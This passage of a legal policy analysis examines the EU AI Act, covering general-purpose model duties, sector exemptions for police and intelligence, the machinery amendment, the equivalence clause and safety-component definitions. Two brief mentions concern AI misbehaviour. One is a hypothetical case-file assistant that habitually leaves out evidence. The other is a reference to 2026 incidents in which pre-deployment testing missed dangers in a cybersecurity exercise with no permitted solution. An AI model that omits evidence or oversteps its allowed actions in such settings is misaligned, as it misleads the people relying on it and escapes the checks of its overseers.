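Chapter V of the AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from the systems built on them. Its duties have applied since August 2025, though developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Under Article 53, developers must document their models and give companies or authorities that build on them enough information to understand what the models can and cannot do. Article 55 also requires developers of models with systemic risk to test their models, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, and to reduce EU-wide risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

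These duties apply to the model, whoever uses it. If a police force builds its case-file assistant on a commercial model, the developer has had to examine that model. The same is true for an intelligence service, because the national security exclusion in Article 2(3) mentions AI systems but not models. The service would therefore benefit indirectly from the Act, even though every entry in its column of the table is "absent".

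How much this helps depends on where the fault arises. The developer tests the model in general, but the force adds its own instructions, files and search tools, and a habit of leaving out evidence may appear only with those additions. Such a habit is also unlikely to count as a systemic risk, which must affect the whole EU market, for example through harm to public safety or fundamental rights that spreads at scale. The 2026 incidents show that testing can miss even the dangers developers look for. Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation and reality.

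If the assistant fails, the police may withhold the operational details, so the model's developer may not learn enough to correct it. An intelligence service does not have to report anything. If the police force becomes a provider by turning an ordinary office assistant into a high-risk tool, the original supplier normally has to help it with documentation and testing, unless the supplier had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

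A ministry that trained its own model for internal use would probably not place it on the market, so Chapter V would not apply. A ministry might instead prefer a freely downloadable model because it can run it on its own computers, but developers of such models are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model has systemic risk.

Chapter V helps the regulator more than it helps the police force. A regulator that cannot finish investigating a high-risk police system because it lacks information about the underlying model can ask the AI Office, which must supply whatever information the Office considers relevant within 30 days. An intelligence service's tool has no regulator under the Act, so no regulator could make this request about it.

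### How a few exempt systems can outweigh the rest

The number of systems that a safeguard covers says little about how much harm it prevents. The following numbers are invented to illustrate this.

Suppose authorities use 1,000 AI systems, 100 of which are exempt from a safeguard. Expected harm is the size of a possible harm multiplied by its probability. Each of the 900 ordinary systems causes one unit of expected harm a year, and each exempt system causes 20.

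- The ordinary systems cause 900 units and the exempt ones 2,000, so the exempt tenth accounts for 69% of the total of 2,900.
- A safeguard that halves harm in the ordinary systems prevents 450 units, about 16% of the total.
- If the same safeguard covered all 1,000 systems, it would prevent 1,450 units, or 50%.

The result depends mostly on the assumption that an exempt system causes 20 times as much harm as an ordinary one, which nobody has measured. If it caused five times as much, the exempt group would account for 36% of the total harm, and the limited safeguard would prevent 32%. The argument for a high multiplier is that a wrong result in an exempt sector can lead to an arrest, a deportation or secret surveillance. But the worst documented harm in this field came from a childcare benefits scheme, which the AI Act would treat as ordinary administration. It is also hard to measure a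 wrongful arrest and a lost home in the same unit.

The illustration also assumes that the safeguard does nothing for the exempt systems. That may be nearly true for intelligence services, but the table shows that much of the protection still applies to police and migration authorities. If the remaining safeguards cut harm in the exempt systems by a quarter, total harm would fall by 33%, about twice as much as in the basic case. The calculation ignores the systems' benefits and assumes that extending the safeguard would do no damage. If publishing details of a police tool helped criminals to avoid it, extending the safeguard would not achieve the full 50% reduction.

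Finally, the calculation treats the systems as separate, although many authorities may build on the same few general-purpose models. Sharing models does not change the average harm, but one hidden fault could affect hundreds of exempt and ordinary systems in the same month. It also makes improvements to a model more valuable. With these numbers, a fix in a shared model that cut harm by only 16% in all 1,000 systems would prevent slightly more harm than a safeguard that halved harm in the 900.

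## Can a sector be let out without lowering protection?

The calculation about exempt systems assumed that a sector loses a safeguard without a replacement. In principle, a sector's own law could protect people just as well, and the EU is now trying this with machinery. Under the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, most of the AI Act's high-risk duties will not apply directly to AI in machines such as industrial robots and forklift trucks. The Commission must instead write matching duties into the law on machines.

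### How the machinery change works

Annex I to the AI Act lists EU product laws in two sections. A product with high-risk AI that falls under a Section A law, such as those on lifts, toys and medical devices, must comply with both that law and the AI Act. Section B lists the laws, such as those on cars and aircraft, that are meant to include their own AI requirements. The amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B.

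The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces an older directive in January 2027. One of its annexes sets out safety requirements for machines sold in the EU. The Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to this annex through delegated acts, which are rules that it adopts itself under a power from Parliament and the Council. The new requirements have to reflect:

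- the AI Act's requirements for the system, from risk management and data quality to logging, human oversight and accuracy;
- the manufacturer's duties to manage quality, keep logs, monitor the product after sale and report serious incidents.

The delegated acts for machinery must apply by 2 August 2028 and protect people to a level consistent with the AI Act. For aircraft, the Commission only has to take the Act's requirements "into account" when it writes new rules, and it has no deadline. Machinery therefore has a stronger guarantee than aircraft, but a weaker one than if the Act applied directly.

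### The unions' objection

*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, by two leaders of the European Trade Union Confederation (Ståhl and Romani, 2026), describes a hypothetical forklift truck with AI emergency braking. The system fails to recognise a colleague who steps out from behind some boxes, and only the driver's reaction prevents an accident. Afterwards nobody can establish whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault.

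Ståhl and Romani fear a gap in protection until 2028 and weaker safeguards after that. Until standards for AI in machines exist, manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act. But Ståhl and Romani argue that a standard can only explain how to meet a legal duty and cannot create one.

The gap is smaller than they suggest. The AI Act's duties for AI in products do not start until 2 August 2028, so a forklift truck sold in 2027 would not have had to meet them even if machinery had stayed in Section A. A gap will open only if the Commission misses its deadline or if Parliament or the Council rejects its delegated acts, since nothing in the amendment would then restore the AI Act's duties. Legislators could have prevented this by keeping machinery in Section A until the replacement applied, which would have cost manufacturers nothing before August 2028.

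The Machinery Regulation contains a few AI-specific obligations, although Ståhl and Romani also write that it has no equivalent ones. Machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" must stay within their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at any time. Their safety software must record data about its decisions for a year. An outside body must always assess safety components that rely on self-evolving machine learning, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*.

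In the forklift example, there might therefore be a record of why the brake did not engage. But manufacturers have to provide it only to national authorities checking compliance, so the workers' safety representative could not demand it. It is also unclear whether "self-evolving" covers a model that stops learning before the machine goes on sale. The regulation does not yet have rules on the quality of training data.

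Some protection is lost however well the Commission does its job, because it must transfer only the duties of manufacturers, not those of the employers who use the machines. Article 26 of the AI Act would have required employers to put trained people in charge of oversight, and to tell workers and their representatives before using high-risk AI at work. A 1989 directive still obliges employers to consult workers about new technology, and the Machinery Regulation lets states add their own rules on using machines.

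AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* adds that machinery law deals with physical safety, but AI in machines can also affect the pace of work, allocate tasks and monitor workers. Annex III of the AI Act still covers much of this separately, because it lists systems that monitor and evaluate workers as high-risk. A robot that sets too fast a pace for everyone would probably fall outside that entry, although the Machinery Regulation directs manufacturers to avoid a machine-determined work rate.

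### The case for the change

Manufacturers reasonably complained that a company building one machine with one AI safety function would have had to interpret two laws and follow two sets of standards. The European Parliament approved the amendment by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and presented it as an end to overlapping rules. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a statement by the technology industry's association, puts the saving at up to 600,000 euros in the first year for a typical small or medium-sized company.

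For products in Section A, the AI Act already made its requirements part of the assessment under the product's own law, and let companies combine their risk and quality management. Manufacturers mostly save the effort of working out how the two laws fit together. DIGITALEUROPE overstates the problem when it attributes the saving to the end of a double conformity assessment.

industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, asked what evidence showed that the burden was disproportionate. The Commission had published a supporting analysis but no separate impact assessment, and its original proposal did not include the machinery change, according to the Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026). (The department belongs to the government of Northern Ireland, where EU machinery law still applies.) The same document gives the UK government's view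 that relatively few machines currently count as high-risk. That weakens both sides' arguments, since few workers lose a safeguard for now and few manufacturers save anything.

The German machinery industry association VDMA had asked for this move, but said it would rather keep the original rules than accept a halfway solution. The result may be such a compromise, because manufacturers will not know their exact duties until the Commission has written them.

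### The equivalence clause

Products that stayed in Section A got a different arrangement. Talks on the amendment broke down in April 2026 over how to treat AI in industries with their own safety rules, as reported by Köver (2026), in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*. The compromise included the equivalence clause in Article 2(13), which allows limits on specific AI Act duties under two conditions:

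1. The product's own law must protect health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well as the duty in question.
2. The limit must not reduce the overall level of protection under the AI Act.

The clause covers the requirements for high-risk systems and most duties of those who make and sell them, but not employers' duties or incident reporting. For example, EU law already requires makers of medical devices to manage risks throughout a device's life, so the Commission might exempt them from parts of the AI Act's article on risk management. Medical device law has no direct counterpart to the duty to examine training data for bias, so that duty would remain.

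Article 2(13) is safer than the design used for machinery because it keeps the general duty in place until the Commission has found an equivalent. For machinery, legislators removed the general duty first and then ordered a replacement.

The Commission decides what is equivalent. By 2 August 2027, it must adopt delegated acts that specify the systems, the duties, and the conditions and extent of each limit. It should consult experts from the member states, but the clause does not require an independent body to confirm the Commission's findings. Parliament or the Council can block an act by objecting within three months, or six if either extends the period. For the machinery acts, the period is two months, or four if extended. Neither institution can amend an act, and an objection in Parliament needs a majority of all its members.

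The EU courts can annul a delegated act that does not meet the clause's two conditions, so the European consumer organisation BEUC goes too far when, according to Köver, it sees the clause as a back door for deregulation. But the conditions are loosely worded. The product's law need only match the AI Act on health, safety *or* fundamental rights, and a gain in safety might offset a loss of privacy in the "overall" level of protection.

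The Commission already applies a similar test in data protection law, where it decides whether countries outside the EU protect personal data to an essentially equivalent standard. The Court of Justice struck down its decisions on the United States in 2015 and 2020, both times largely because American intelligence agencies had too much access to Europeans' data. The first of the Commission's decisions had stood for 15 years. A court can correct a finding of equivalence that is too generous, but only if someone brings a case, and both of these cases began with complaints by Max Schrems.

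### What counts as a safety component

An AI system in a product is high-risk only if it is a safety component or the product itself, and the law covering the product requires an outside assessment. This requirement counts even if manufacturers can avoid the assessment by following official standards. The July 2026 amendment narrowed the definition of a safety component.

The European Commission's draft guidelines, which predate the new definition, give the example of a gas boiler with an AI system that adjusts combustion to save fuel. A system can qualify as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce a risk to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Saving fuel is not a safety purpose, so the boiler's system could qualify only on the second ground. The Commission considered it a safety component if the boiler's design meant that a fault could produce carbon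 monoxide or cause a fire or explosion. Software that only schedules heating around a household's habits does not qualify, because its mistakes lead to discomfort or higher bills.

The new Article 6(1a) excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of matters such as performance, convenience or automation. The boiler's manufacturer cannot use this exclusion, because under Article 6(1b) any system whose failure would endanger health and safety still qualifies. The manufacturer could take the system out of the category by adding a separate sensor that reliably shuts off the gas, which would also make the boiler safer.

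For most products, then, the new text confirms the Commission's existing view. The main difference is that Article 6(1b) does not mention property, so a system that optimises a boiler's performance, and whose failure could ruin only the boiler, may no longer count. The forklift's emergency brake clearly still counts, since its purpose is to prevent injury. Ståhl and Romani's warning about braking systems concerns any further narrowing of the definition.

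### Could the clause work for policing, migration or tax?

Article 2(13) applies only to AI in products. Extending it to policing would change little, because the lower standard comes from the sector's own law. The LED's logging rules, for example, could not replace the AI Act's, because they require a record of who consulted a database, not of how a model reached its result. The clause would be useful mainly as a test of new exemptions. The closed register of police systems would fail that test, because nothing in the LED informs the public as well as an open register would.

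Some migration rules might allow an exemption without lowering protection. An application for an ETIAS travel permit must be reviewed individually before an official refuses it. On paper, this requirement is stricter than the AI Act's general duty of human oversight and could replace it at that step.

Tax is different because most tax scoring is not on the high-risk list, so there is no general duty with which to compare the sector's law. Legislators would first have to add tax enforcement to the list, then let states show that their own law gives the same protection. Germany could cite the random checks in its Fiscal Code, but would have no equivalent to the AI Act's duty to look for bias. This approach would be less work for tax offices than the full set of duties, and better for taxpayers than the present exemption.

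Finding someone to judge equivalence would be harder for these sectors than for boilers. The Commission would have to compare the AI Act with up to 27 national laws. Governments could object in the Council, but their own police and tax offices would benefit from a generous finding. Equivalence findings for these sectors would probably need approval from an independent body, such as the European Data Protection Board.

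### Other ways to limit an exemption

If a sector's own law does not provide equivalent protection, legislators can still limit the exemption through its wording. Each of the usual methods has a mixed record.

| Method | Where it held | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Closed list | Passenger data: the Court refused to let intelligence services add a purpose | Eurodac: legislators added purposes twice |
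| Prior independent approval | Estonia: prosecutors could not approve access to phone data in their own cases | Bulgaria: judges approved phone taps with a standard text |
| Expiry by default | COVID certificates: ended in 2023 | French camera trial: extended twice |
| Confidential records open to a regulator | Europol: the Supervisor found unsorted data | Sweden: police officers used Clearview AI without authorisation |
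| Duty to report use | Passenger data: figures revealed how many matches were wrong | Message scanning: figures were too patchy to judge |
| Non-regression clause | Poland: protected judges' independence | Germany: did not protect older workers |

Officials must follow a closed list, but the legislature that wrote it can still change it. industriAll Europe complains that, during negotiations on the Machinery Regulation, legislators cut the categories of machine that need an outside assessment from 25 to six, but this is true only of machines that must always have one. Manufacturers of machines on a second list can avoid the assessment by following official standards, as they could for every listed machine under the old directive. The Commission can also move categories between the lists by delegated act, partly on the basis of accident data, so the lists are not entirely closed.

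How well prior approval protects people depends on who gives it and how carefully they review the request. In 2021, the Court of Justice held that a prosecutor who directs an investigation is not independent enough to authorise access to phone data for that investigation. In 2023, it accepted phone taps that Bulgarian judges had approved with a pre-written text that did not mention the individual case, as long as the person concerned could work out the reasons by reading the approval together with the prosecutor's application. From outside, such an approval is hard to distinguish from one given without any review. The AI Act's annual reports on live facial recognition should help, because they must include the number of requests that judges and other authorities decided and the results.

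Expiry dates give opponents bargaining power. The European Parliament won the exclusion of encrypted messages from scanning only after the old derogation had lapsed. By contrast, the Commission's new powers over machinery and equivalence last five years and renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

The AI Act's closed register is too new to judge, but Europol offers a precedent. The European Data Protection Supervisor had enough access to the agency to find the problem, but could not solve it after legislators cancelled the deletion order. A register also contains only what an authority enters, and a police force cannot register a tool that its officers use without its knowledge.

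A duty to report how a system is used works best when the law specifies what to count. The passenger data directive requires states to report how many passengers they select for further examination, and such figures helped persuade the Court to insist on strict human review. Companies that scanned private messages also had to report, but in 2023 the Commission concluded that the data from companies and states were insufficient to judge whether the scanning was proportionate. Legislators still extended the derogation that allowed the scanning. The AI Act requires annual reports on police searches of recorded footage but does not expressly require the number of wrong matches.

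A non-regression clause forbids lowering protection below its existing level. EU labour law has used such clauses since the 1990s, and the Court has read them narrowly. *Mangold* (2005) concerned a German law that lowered the age from which employers could freely hire people on fixed-term contracts from 58 to 52. The Court held that the clause in the EU rules on such contracts did not prevent this, because Germany had not made the change to implement those rules, though the worker won on grounds of age discrimination. In a later case, the Court added that a reduction counts only if it is large enough to affect the law on fixed-term contracts as a whole. It could read the word "overall" in Article 2(13) the same way.

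The Court has been stricter about the independence of judges. In 2021, it held that a member state may not weaken its protection of the rule of law after joining the EU, and a few months later applied this principle to Poland's disciplinary system for judges. The principle comes from the EU treaties, so legislators cannot repeal it through ordinary legislation. A non-regression clause in the AI Act would be an ordinary article, which Parliament and the Council could amend in the same law that lowered the safeguard.
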